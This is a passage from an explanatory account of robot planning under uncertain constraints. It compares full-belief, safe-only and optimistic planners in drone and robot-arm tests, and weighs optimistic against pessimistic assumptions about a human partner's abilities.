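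In a second test, a drone flew through a maze after five demonstrations that revealed little about the size of the obstacles. When it planned with the whole belief, its average control effort was 1.28. A planner that accepted only guaranteed safety used 6.29, because it avoided openings that were probably clear. An optimistic planner averaged 5.51, partly because it explored a likely dead end.

These comparisons favour planning with the whole belief, but the researchers drew the true constraints from the same belief the planner used. The results therefore show how useful a correct belief is, but not what happens when the belief is wrong.

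In a third test, a robot arm reached around a shelf and hit a box that was not in its model. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the program added a second one and planned again. The arm reached its goal after moving its joints a total of 8.19 radians, compared with 143.31 for an optimistic planner. The program could recover because the collision contradicted everything it had considered possible, but it would not have detected a wrong belief that still fitted the evidence.

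An observer that can't maintain a full belief about its partner's abilities needs a default assumption for the ones it is unsure about. An optimistic observer assumes that its partner can do whatever the evidence hasn't ruled out. It will sometimes assign impossible work, but it can learn from the resulting failures. This is a reasonable default when failures do little harm and are easy to notice, as when a person hands a plate back to the robot.

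A pessimistic observer relies only on what it has seen its partner do. It avoids those failures, but it may never discover that it was too cautious. If the robot always carries the laundry upstairs, the person never gets to show that she can do it, and nothing in the record will contradict the belief that she can't. Pessimism makes more sense when one failure could injure someone or destroy the beam. Even then, an occasional safe test, such as offering her an empty basket, would keep the robot from underestimating her indefinitely.
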